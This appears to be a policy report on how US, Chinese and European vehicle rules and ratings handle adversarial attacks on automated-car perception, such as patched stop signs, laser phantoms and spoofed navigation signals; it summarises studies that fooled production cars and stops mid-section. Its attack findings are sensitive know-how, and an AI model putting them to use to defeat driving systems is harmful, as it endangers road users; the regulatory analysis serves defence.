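In April 2025 the Department of Transportation and NHTSA announced the AV Framework, a programme for automated vehicles. Its three principles are to prioritise the safety of vehicles already operating on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. Much of the rulemaking since then has aimed to remove regulatory barriers. For example, NHTSA has proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from the standards on gear displays, windscreen defrosting and wipers. In June 2026 it also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme proposed under the Biden administration, after industry comments suggested that few companies would join.

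On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting a rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems (ADS), which it expects to produce one or more federal standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will first seek comments to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. NHTSA aims to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

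Stopping at a stop sign would be an obvious competency to include. Construction zones and school buses may get attention first, because Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with both. NHTSA could test the stop-sign competency with only a clean sign, or also with a few signs that have specified stickers on them. NHTSA didn't mention attackers in its July 2026 account of the rulemaking.

The UN's Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, which the United States voted for, may be hard to turn into a federal standard. It relies heavily on safety cases, which someone has to judge, but the statute requires federal standards to be stated in objective terms. NHTSA could more easily adopt the regulation's requirement to obey traffic rules and write its own test for compliance.

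The performance rulemaking concerns ADS, so it leaves out Level 2 cars. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate vehicles, reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems. It recommended that NHTSA develop safety regulations for such systems. According to Covington, NHTSA had not responded by mid-2026.

### Exemptions as a way to ask questions

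NHTSA has more freedom when a company asks for an exemption, because it can attach any terms it considers appropriate. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet every federal standard, such as a robotaxi without a brake pedal. Since June 2025, NHTSA has been willing to set the terms for vehicles with automated driving systems through "operational authorizations", which it can change as the system develops. It could therefore require a robotaxi company to report how its vehicles respond to altered signs before it expands to another city.

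One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles. This would give NHTSA a reason to ask about perception attacks, because a human driver in an ordinary car would normally still recognise a stop sign altered with a patch.

NHTSA's interim guidance for applicants has a section on the information the agency finds useful when reviewing ADS vehicles. The agency's July 2026 summary of the guidance doesn't mention cybersecurity or attacks. NHTSA asked for comments on how to improve the guidance, so commenters could reasonably have suggested that it request evidence on sensor manipulation, following G.6.

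However, this source of influence is shrinking. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car, with pedals and mirrors, meets the standards and needs no exemption. As NHTSA adapts more standards to driverless vehicles, companies have fewer reasons to apply for one.

### Would a crash report reveal an attack?

Under Standing General Order 2021-01, companies must report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA reduced the reporting requirements in June 2025. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contact with companies under the revised order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

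Like the UN reporting thresholds, the order does not cover a taxi that runs a patched stop sign at an empty junction, because there is no crash to report. If a laser phantom makes the taxi brake and another car hits it, the crash may be reportable, but it would look like an ordinary rear-end collision unless someone found the laser.

An investigation that NHTSA began in May 2026 into Texas crashes involving Avride's ADS suggests how the agency might interpret such cases. Covington reports that NHTSA grouped the crashes by driving behaviour, such as changing lanes or responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Grouping crashes this way is a sensible method for finding a weak driving system, but an attack would appear in the same categories, as a failure to respond to a sign or an unexplained stop, so investigators would have to look for a hostile cause separately.

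NHTSA has to show a safety need to justify a new standard, which is harder when its main source of data on automated crashes is poorly suited to revealing attacks. The agency is working on a rule to make the crash reporting requirements permanent, and could use it to add a question about suspected interference with sensors or signs.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and its cybersecurity plan

The leading bill on automated cars is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February. A manufacturer would need a safety case before selling an automated driving system (ADS) or a vehicle equipped with one. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases. The manufacturer would give its safety case to NHTSA only on request, and the bill doesn't require approval or an independent review.

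The safety case would have to describe the manufacturer's cybersecurity plan, including a written policy for detecting and responding to "cyber attacks, unauthorized intrusions, and false vehicle control commands". The plan would also need processes for identifying and reducing reasonably foreseeable cyber risks to safety. The bill doesn't define any of the three quoted terms, so their ordinary meanings matter.

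| Attack | Cyber attack | Unauthorized intrusion | False vehicle control command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a stop sign | Arguable | No | Unlikely |
| Laser pulses that create a phantom | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Forged satellite-navigation signals | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Malware inside the lidar | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Forged braking message on the car's internal network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

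A patch isn't an intrusion, because nobody enters the vehicle or its computers. A "vehicle control command" more naturally means an instruction to the brakes, steering or motor, though someone could call an altered stop sign a false command because stop signs tell drivers what to do. When the patch works, the car's own planner sends a genuine command based on a mistake.

It is unclear whether the remaining term, "cyber attacks", covers the patch. NHTSA would administer the law, and its 2022 guidance already treats road sign modification as a cybersecurity risk, which supports including the patch. But courts often interpret a vague term by the terms listed beside it, and here those are intrusions and control commands, which both concern the vehicle's electronics. That supports excluding the patch, so a manufacturer that left patches out of its plan would have a reasonable defence. The case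 for including the laser is stronger because the laser feeds a false signal into an electronic sensor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a replacement text drafted three days after the bill was introduced, changes the last phrase to "false and malicious vehicle control commands". The new wording still doesn't cover the patch, which isn't a command. The replacement also makes it optional for the safety case to describe how the company monitors its vehicles in use, although monitoring is how a company would probably notice a new attack.

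The bill requires the safety case to explain how the vehicle can comply with traffic laws. The vehicle must also be able to detect and respond to relevant objects and events "likely to be present" where it operates. The traffic-law requirement is the better basis for covering the patch, as it is in the UN regulations. Under the detection requirement, a manufacturer could argue that hostile patches are too rare to be likely anywhere.

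Even if the patch falls within the cybersecurity plan, the manufacturer would have to describe its policies and processes, and the bill sets no level of robustness. A company could therefore have a careful process for assessing attacks on signs and still sell a taxi that fails to stop at an attacked stop sign.

The proposed crash database has a similar gap. Manufacturers would report the time, place, vehicles, injuries and circumstances of each serious crash, but the bill includes no separate entry for a suspected attack. A manufacturer that knew about a patch could mention it in the summary of circumstances.

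California had already adopted very similar wording in its 2018 rules for deploying driverless cars. Manufacturers had to certify that their vehicles met current industry standards for dealing with cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false vehicle control commands. The same doubt about the patch applies to this wording. "Industry standards" would now most naturally mean ISO/SAE 21434, which can cover a hostile patch but doesn't set a required level of robustness for the classifier.

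The SELF DRIVE Act would limit the requirements states can add to federal ones. A state could not ban the sale of an ADS vehicle whose manufacturer had prepared the required safety case, so a state law requiring driverless taxis to pass a pre-sale test on road signs with patches stuck on them would probably be invalid. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration and insurance. The bill would also preserve common-law liability, including for claims brought after an attack.

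### Automated trucks and the end of the congressional session

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway funding bill, contains separate rules for automated trucks and buses (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The Department of Transportation would have two years to develop a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This comparison has the same weakness as the UN's comparison with a competent and careful driver, because a manufacturer could compare average crash rates and leave out patched signs.

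The bill also calls for a study of the cybersecurity and physical risks of advanced transport technology, and another on whether NHTSA's incident reporting is adequate. Both could examine perception attacks. The bill would also bar the department and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar from "countries of concern". This might reduce the risk of malware hidden in a sensor, but it would not prevent an attacker from aiming a laser at the sensor from the roadside.

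Contrary to the title of Peters and colleagues' briefing, only a committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The full House had not debated it or voted on it, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), an article for an advocacy group that opposes the bill. Davis thought a vote before the new Congress was unlikely.

The SELF DRIVE Act had made less progress. As of June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it, though its leaders hoped to add it to the final highway package. By 30 November, Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, and Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) listed neither bill among the priorities.

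Any pending bill lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and a member would have to reintroduce it. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the House transport committee, wants to use the BUILD America 250 Act as the starting point for a new highway bill. If the next Congress also revives the SELF DRIVE Act, it could remove the doubt about patches by adding NHTSA's list of sensor attacks to the cybersecurity plan.

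## What do China's mandatory vehicle standards require?

Unlike the United States, China requires government approval before a vehicle goes on sale, and manufacturers may not make, sell or import vehicles that fail a mandatory national standard. Mandatory standards carry the prefix "GB", recommended ones "GB/T" and guidance documents "GB/Z". Three mandatory standards matter most for perception attacks: GB 44495-2024 on cybersecurity, GB 47955-2026 on driver assistance and GB 44721-2026 on automated driving systems (ADS). Only the cybersecurity standard is in force in December 2026. It prescribes tests in much more detail than UN Regulation 155, but they cover the car's connections, messages, software and stored data, not what its cameras and lidars detect on the road.

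### The cybersecurity standard

China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB 44495, *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It originally covered cars, buses, vans and lorries, as well as trailers with at least one electronic control unit. An amendment in January 2026 dropped the trailers and applied the standard to new types whose makers seek approval from 1 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and worked with experts in China to check it.

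Much of the standard resembles Regulation 155, including the requirements for a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), a risk assessment and tests by the manufacturer. Inspectors read a summary of the manufacturer's work and then examine the underlying documents at the company.

The summary must be in Chinese. A 2022 trial of the draft standard suggests why the language and location of documents matter. The drafting group reported that some joint ventures and foreign companies kept documents abroad, and that foreign engineering teams did not give their Chinese colleagues complete risk assessments. If most of a risk assessment is kept abroad, an inspector can't tell that it omits attacks such as patches on stop signs.

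GB 44495 differs from Regulation 155 mainly in setting specific technical requirements and prescribing tests for them. For example, a tester scans the car's external connections for serious vulnerabilities that an official database published at least six months earlier. The tester also looks for network ports the car doesn't need, and sends forged remote-control commands to see whether the car obeys them. This partly addresses the complaint China's expert made in 2022 that Regulation 155 lacked pass/fail criteria.

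In the 2022 trial of the draft's 80 test items, six testing organisations used vehicles from 12 manufacturers. They accepted 54 of the test methods, found that 17 needed changes and did not try the other 9. Seven of those 9 concerned V2X radio, which none of the vehicles had.

### What the technical clauses cover

The technical requirements fall into four groups. The descriptions below of software updates and data come from the drafting group's note on the 2022 consultation draft, so the final wording may differ.

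| Clauses | What the car must do | Perception attack they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| External connections | Reject forged remote commands; control access through USB and diagnostic ports | Malware that reaches the lidar by one of these routes |
| Communication | Check the certificates of V2X senders; protect wireless channels against tampering | A radio message about a vehicle that isn't there |
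| Software updates | Accept only genuine, unaltered update packages | A doctored classifier sent as an update |
| Data | Protect keys, identity data and "critical data" from unauthorised changes | Deletion of stop signs from the car's map |

The last two protections have limits. A manufacturer that unknowingly trains its classifier on poisoned data will send out the result as a genuine update, and the car will accept it. The manufacturer also decides which data count as critical, so the map is protected only if it lists the map.

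None of the clauses that the drafting group explained concerns false input to a camera, radar or lidar. The closest one required the car to recognise "malicious" V2X, diagnostic and proprietary data. The group said "data" was a broad term that could refer to malicious messages, and that each manufacturer would define malicious data and give the tester a list. A manufacturer could include false lidar echoes, but it would have little reason to, because that would make the test harder.

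Research on this kind of test also treats false input as a problem with messages. *C-V2X Vehicle Malicious Data Identification Capability Test Method* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), co-written by staff of the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, classifies attacks by whether the sender is legitimate, whether the message is consistent and whether it passes the security checks. The researchers then generated invalid messages to see whether the vehicle rejected them. Checking the sender can't help a vehicle detect a patch on a stop sign, because the patch has no sender.

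Even satellite positioning gets less attention in GB 44495 than in Regulation 155, which lists forged satellite-navigation messages as an example of an attack. GB 44495 requires integrity protection for all external wireless channels except two very short-range kinds, and a satellite signal could count as one of the covered channels. But the drafting group said the clause was mainly for channels whose protocol can support integrity protection, so it probably doesn't cover receivers that use ordinary unauthenticated satellite signals.

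### Would a tester try a patched stop sign?

GB 44495 defines a threat almost exactly as Regulation 155 does, and its definition of cybersecurity also covers the vehicle's functions. The argument that a patched stop sign is a cyber threat is therefore about as strong in China as under Regulation 155. The risk assessment must consider how the vehicle's parts interact with each other and with external systems, but a road sign hardly counts as a system.

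If a taxi company does include the patch in its risk assessment, none of the standard's technical requirements would help. The company must take another measure, such as checking the camera's output against a map, and explain why it is reasonable. It must also test the measure itself.

An outside tester probably wouldn't repeat that test, because the prescribed tests check only the standard's technical requirements. The drafting group wrote in 2022 that assessors would review a manufacturer's measures beyond those requirements without testing them. Under Regulation 155, by contrast, an authority could choose to test the map check by driving the taxi past a patched sign. China's more detailed standard could therefore lead to less outside testing of this defence.

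This is because the drafting group wanted a baseline that suited the whole industry and decided to consider the vehicle as a whole, without separate requirements for components or levels of automation. A driverless taxi therefore faces the same cybersecurity requirements as a car with a human driver.

Under the standard, whether two vehicles count as the same type depends on their central gateway, update system, cellular equipment, wireless protocols and external ports, among other things. The criteria don't mention cameras, lidars or recognition software. So a manufacturer could probably replace its sign classifier without new cybersecurity tests, unless it had recorded the classifier as a cybersecurity measure or the change affected the vehicle's electronic architecture.

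One weakness of the UN system is that a company can go to a more lenient authority for approval. A company can't avoid Chinese tests this way because China is outside the 1958 agreement.

### Driver assistance from January 2027

GB 47955-2026, which covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have such a system, according to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026), a report in a state science and technology newspaper.

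The standard sets different requirements for systems that stay in a single lane, systems that work across several lanes and "Navigate on Autopilot" systems, which follow a planned route. Assessors use track tests, road tests and document checks. Li describes requirements for how the system functions, what data it records, how it interacts with the driver and how the manufacturer trains users, but mentions no requirement about attacks or sensor interference.

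Track and road tests could still reveal some of the weaknesses that attackers exploit. For instance, a car that fails to recognise a partly hidden sign in an ordinary test may also be easy to fool with a sticker. But even a car that passes could miss a sign with an optimised patch on it.

### Automated driving from July 2027

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 ADS. China issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a recommended standard from 2024. It excludes automated parking, for which China published a separate draft in October.

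Like the UN's Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving, the standard requires a safety management system, a file of safety evidence and performance at least as good as a competent and attentive human driver's. As under the UN rules, the last requirement implies that the taxi should stop at a patched stop sign.

China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule built on the draft GTR with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. For perception, the most important addition is a standard set of test scenarios adapted to Chinese roads. Third-party organisations must run confirmatory tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation, according to the Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Under the draft GTR, such tests were optional for each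 country.

These tests follow three recommended standards, one for each method. A draft local standard from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, gives an idea of what track testing involves. It includes tests on recognising traffic signals, road infrastructure, obstacles, pedestrians and other vehicles, with an annex on testing at night and in special weather. Its security tests cover V2X communication, and the accompanying explanation describes them as an addition to the national track standard. The draft's contents list has no group of tests for altered signs or lasers aimed at the sensors.

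The published summaries of GB 44721 don't mention attacks on sensors either, but they describe two provisions that could limit the harm from such an attack. According to TechNode, the standard specifies when the vehicle must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a safe stop, and it covers remote assistance. A taxi that detects a mismatch between its camera and its map over a stop sign could carry out the manoeuvre or use remote assistance.

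Another mandatory standard may be better suited to testing how vehicles respond to an altered sign. On 3 September 2026, China opened consultation on a draft that sets out how to test whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August, would require a vehicle to pass such a test at a qualified institution before its maker could get permission to produce or import it. Stopping at a stop sign would be a natural part of the test, and the institution could repeat the run with a printed patch on the sign if the final standard required it.

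### The access pilot

China began approving automated vehicles before GB 44721 was ready. In November 2023 four ministries launched a pilot programme that allows production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles to get approval and then operate in designated areas. They announced the first nine groups of participants in June 2024. The first two approvals came on 15 December 2025, for Level 3 versions of Changan's Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S.

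In a pilot, officials can ask about risks that the standards leave out, because they deal with a few named models and decide where those may drive. An earlier draft guide on approving Level 3 and 4 vehicles would have supported such questions. It required companies to protect vehicles from "attack, intrusion, interference and destruction", and "interference" could describe a laser aimed at a lidar. However, the phrase appears in an article on network security, which favours a narrower reading. The draft also listed weather, light and the electromagnetic environment among the operating conditions that a manufacturer had to define. A manufacturer might use those conditions to exclude places with strong radio interference, but it can't know in advance where an attacker will set up a laser.

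### Recommended standards on sensor security

China's recommended standards largely follow the international division between safety and cybersecurity. GB/T 46194-2025 adopts the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 unchanged, while GB/T 43267-2023 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The China Society of Automotive Engineers has also published a two-part standard on SOTIF for perception systems. One part explains how to analyse triggering conditions, and the other how to test passenger cars. A team could use these methods to test a perception system against printed patches, although SOTIF doesn't normally cover attacks.

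GB 48320-2026, a mandatory standard that takes effect in October 2027, sets security requirements for "spatio-temporal data sensing systems". It comes from the Ministry of Natural Resources and the national committee on geographic information, so despite its title, it is probably mainly about the mapping data that cars collect. The recommended standard on vehicle data mentions cameras and radar. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, it requires manufacturers to match the precision of these sensors to what the car's functions need. The standard limits what the sensors record but doesn't address what an attacker might show them.

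The most relevant national document is still a draft. On 10 November 2026, a national standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles, with comments due by 10 December. One covers information security requirements and test methods for automotive AI, and another covers testing end-to-end driving systems. The information security draft would be an obvious place to address adversarial examples, but all six would become GB/Z guidance documents, which manufacturers need not follow.

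The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025) is a consultation draft of a much more specific local standard, covering driverless cars, drones and robots. The city's police proposed it, and its drafters include Tsinghua University and Baidu.

The draft tells testers to build three main sets of data. The first contains ordinary scenes, the second adds disturbances such as noise or heavy obstruction, and the third contains adversarial examples made with at least five attack algorithms. Each type of adversarial example needs at least 100 samples, or at least 10 if the tester captures them through a real sensor. The tester runs everything at least three times and calculates, among other measures, the attack success rate:

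attack success rate = samples that make the system err ÷ all samples tested

An annex gives examples of attacks, including adversarial patches, blinding a camera, projecting light onto objects and using laser pulses to create false lidar points. These examples are far closer to the patched stop sign and the laser phantom than anything in GB 44495.

The draft still leaves testers a lot of freedom. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a system can't fail the test. The tester may feed altered images directly into the software, without printing a patch or using a laser, and may choose five weak algorithms. The draft describes one of its own examples, the fast gradient sign method, as quick but of limited effect.

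Ten physical samples are also very few. If an attack worked a quarter of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail in about 6% of cases (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), and the report would show a success rate of zero. Repeating the same ten samples three times wouldn't help much, because the repeats aren't independent. A manufacturer could use the procedure to compare two versions of its classifier, but an approval authority would need to specify the attacks, require more physical samples and set a pass mark before it could use the results to refuse to approve a car.

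## Do approval tests and consumer ratings attack the perception system?

European approval authorities are allowed to put a patch on a stop sign and test how a car responds, but little in the published procedures suggests that any of them do. Consumer ratings now vary their test conditions more than they used to, but only in ordinary ways, such as adding glare and street furniture. Most of the public evidence on how production cars respond to attacks comes from university researchers. Their attempts to hide real signs from cars have mostly failed, but a recent attempt to make cars detect false signs worked almost every time.

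### Which tests Italy repeats

Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer tests its own security measures and the technical service checks a sample. Under the Italian Type Approval Authority's 2022 guidelines, the technical service, an office of the transport ministry, studies the risk analysis and earlier test results. It then chooses some of the physical tests and supervises a repeat at the manufacturer's site or an accredited laboratory, normally with help from outside experts. It should give particular attention to the threats in Annex 5 of the regulation.

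This procedure can catch a badly done test but is less likely to reveal that the manufacturer skipped one. If nobody drove the car past a patched sign during development, there is no such test to repeat, and Annex 5 doesn't mention one. The guidelines' provisions on vehicle testing don't list any attack on a camera, a lidar or a recognition model. The technical service may look beyond the risks the manufacturer rated as relevant, so it could still ask for a patch test if its team thought of one.

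The team has little time and may have little relevant training. The guidelines allow at most 17 days for the whole vehicle approval, including two for repeating tests, and the team can be as small as two people. Its cybersecurity expert needs a degree in engineering or architecture, five years in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, but doesn't need a qualification in machine learning.

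The assessors score eight requirements from 0 to 2. A vehicle passes if it averages at least 1.7 (14 of the 16 points), has no zeros, and does well in the repeated tests. A manufacturer could therefore pass with a 1 for the adequacy of its own testing, the score for something incomplete or undocumented.

An applicant must also declare that it has not applied for the same approval in another country and that no authority has refused that approval. This makes it harder to try one authority after another, but a company can still apply to a lenient one first.

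The test reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often technical services go further than this. An Italian office, for example, may have tried a printed patch or aimed a laser at a lidar without any public record. The guidelines also describe only one country's practice, and other authorities may do more or less.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars and publishes star ratings, added "robustness" to its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes this as consistent performance under realistic variation. It is different from adversarial robustness. Euro NCAP had found that manufacturers could tune a system to do well at the exact test points without making it equally good elsewhere.

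In the tests for frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score still comes from standard conditions. Another 10% comes from an extended range, with changes such as higher speeds, and the last 10% from "robustness layers", which each add a complication to a standard test. Some layers change how the other road user moves. The others concern perception:

| What changes | Examples | How Euro NCAP checks it |
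|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | A stand-up scooter instead of a bicycle | Manufacturer's data |
| Appearance | Colour, shape, accessories | Manufacturer's data |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice | Manufacturer's data |
| Light | Low sun, darkness, headlamp glare | Manufacturer's data, with optional track tests for darkness and headlamps |
| Clutter | Street furniture, other road users | Manufacturer's data, with optional track tests |
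| Obstruction | Parked vehicles in a different arrangement | Manufacturer's data, with optional track tests |

None of these variations is meant to deceive the car. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact positions of the poles, bins, bollards and parked bicycles for the track tests. One test includes traffic signs, mounted on a pole on a traffic island, while a pedestrian crosses the road. The signs serve as clutter, and the laboratory checks whether the car brakes for the pedestrian, not whether it reads the signs.

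A laboratory can't easily add its own attack. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) allows only test targets from an approved list, so a tester would probably need Euro NCAP's approval before dressing the pedestrian dummy in a shirt with an adversarial pattern.

Road signs matter more in the part of the rating that covers speed-limit information. Euro NCAP now checks the accuracy of this information on real roads as well as on the test track, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). A drive on public roads will include some faded, dirty or partly hidden signs, but it will include a hostile patch only by chance.

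The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States and C-NCAP in China also rate automatic braking. Both base their tests on common types of crash, and neither is known to use patterns designed to fool a camera.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate search

A car that copes with rain, glare and dark clothing may still fail against a pattern designed to defeat it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used an AI image generator to make such patterns. The pictures look like street art or a logo to people, but a car reads them as traffic signs. The generator adjusted each picture repeatedly, guided by how strongly a sign detector responded to it.

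In digital tests, pictures produced with guidance from the detector caused it to report a stop sign 82.2% of the time. Without that guidance, the success rate fell to 0.9%. A laboratory that tested a car with a hundred unguided pictures would expect about one false stop sign and might reasonably conclude that the car was hard to fool. Natural variations are like the unguided pictures because nobody has chosen them for their effect on this detector. An adaptive attacker can also repeat the search after the manufacturer retrains the model.

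Tests with ordinary variations can still reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. In early research with four cars, Euro NCAP found that traffic cones beside the car's path, or a parked car in a simple crossing scenario, sharply reduced some cars' braking performance. Anyone could put out cones on purpose without knowing about machine learning, so a good result in these tests rules out some of the easiest attacks.

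### Hiding a sign from a production car

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving, even though the researchers designed the signs without access to the car's software. The result didn't show how many other cars had the same weakness.

In the broadest test so far, by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 attempts to hide a sign failed. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks, designed each using two freely available detectors, and printed them for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Each car drove past each relevant sign three times on the roof of a car park. The average success rate against the production cars was 6.67%, compared with the 51.6%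 that the original papers had reported against models other than the one the attack was designed on.

Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major reason. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. Such a car stores a sign after one brief detection, so a false sign only has to work once, while a patch that hides a real sign has to work during the whole approach.

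Suppose the approach gives the car *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. Then:

chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ⁿ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the false sign about 97% of the time. A laboratory that averaged results over all video frames would report 50% for both. The formulas require success in each frame to be independent of the others, which is only roughly true because a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next.

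Memory doesn't fully explain why attacks failed, since the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack and the only car fooled did remember them. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from that car, which still recognised speed-limit signs under attack. Attacks probably also failed because the attackers had no access to the cars' own models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success rates of up to 91.95%, but in digital tests with full access to the model.

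The low success rate may also make production cars look safer than they are. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination of car and patch, because an attack that worked on half of all passes would still fail three times running in one case out of eight. The evidence for the overall finding is much stronger, because three failures in a row occurred in 28 combinations.

The cars were also travelling at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a single detection is enough, the cars had several times as many chances to detect the sign despite the patch as they would have had at 30 mph. Hiding attacks could therefore work better at normal road speeds.

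### Making a false sign appear

Ma and colleagues tested the easier attack, making a car report a sign that isn't there, on two production cars from leading brands. They printed their pictures as posters 60 centimetres square, meant to make one car report a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The cars drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared on the displays in 97% of passes.

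This fits the memory explanation. The researchers moved the car away after each pass so that the sign wouldn't stay in its memory for the next one. The attack also transferred well between models. In digital tests, pictures designed on one detector fooled eight detectors, including that one, 82.7% of the time on average. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign.

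Both studies measured what appeared on the car's display. Neither showed a production car driving through a junction or braking for a false sign. Ma and colleagues tested the vehicle's response in a simulator, where it stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. A car that only displays the speed limit might only mislead its driver, while one that adjusts its own speed might slow down sharply on a fast road. An official test would need to measure braking as well as check the display.

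### PRISSMA and the Joint Research Centre

The French project PRISSMA, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, aimed to define ways to validate the security of AI-based transport. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* (Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues), the project's threat study, covers a whole transport service, including vehicles, roadside equipment, control centres and the places where developers train the AI models. It lists sensor data among the assets whose integrity needs protection.

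The study goes well beyond Regulation 155. It surveys threats to the sensors that observe the road, adversarial examples made with and without access to the model, and possible defences. From these and other threats, the team selected the ones for which PRISSMA should provide security assessments. This work prepared for a later stage on security objectives, so the study doesn't specify an adversarial patch for an authority to print or how many test runs to carry out.

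The attacks on a sign-recognition model in the Joint Research Centre's 2021 report with ENISA used only digital images. The report didn't set up an approval test for cars.

### Should official tests include attacks?

The four-car study is a good argument for including attacks in official tests. Every car recognised the unaltered signs on all three passes, so an ordinary test would have found no difference between the cars. Only the attacks showed that someone could reliably hide a stop sign from one of the cars. Its owners may still not know, because the researchers told the manufacturer but agreed not to publish which model it was. An authority could refuse approval until the manufacturer fixed the problem, and a rating programme could publish the result.

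The time required is a real objection, though less to a small test than to a thorough one. Wang and colleagues took more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, so the same routine would add at least 240 hours of track time a year. The researchers estimate that thirty passes per sign would take at least ten hours per car, and the daylight would change during that time. A small set of patches could fit into the two days that Italy allows for repeated tests, but would leave less time for everything else. A skilled team that kept redesigning its patches for each car would need much longer.

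Attacks also go out of date. One of the three methods in the four-car study fooled a production car in its original 2022 paper but failed against all four cars. An older method for making false signs worked in 98.6% of digital trials on the detector it was designed for, but in at most about 20% on each of seven others. Cars that the newer pictures can fool would probably have passed a test built on either method. Testers would have to update their attacks regularly, and cars approved against an old set would remain on the road.

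Manufacturers might also train their models on the official patches. Euro NCAP's experience with narrow tuning makes this a serious concern, but its new tests suggest a partial answer. For the layers that change how a road user moves, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction with randomly selected tests. A tester could do something similar with patches the manufacturer has never seen, using the same set for every car that year to keep the comparison fair. It would need to keep the designs secret until manufacturers had time to respond, since attackers could use any published patch that works.

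These objections apply more to making a fixed patch test a condition of approval than to official attack testing in general. Even a modest test could be useful for finding a car like the one that missed the stop sign every time, as long as nobody presents a pass as proof that the car is secure. A rating programme could start testing sooner than an approval authority because it can revise its protocols without changing the law, but its ratings are voluntary and can't keep a vulnerable car off the market.

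## Can robustness to attack be written as a requirement that a test can check?

Suppose a regulator wants driverless taxis to stop at stop signs even when someone has stuck a patch on the sign, and writes the requirement "Perception shall be robust to adversarial attack." No test could check this, because it doesn't specify the attack, what the car has to do or how often it may fail. A manufacturer could claim compliance by showing that its classifier copes with one weak patch, while a strict tester could fail every car by covering the whole sign with a poster.

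### Specifying the attacker, the road and the outcome

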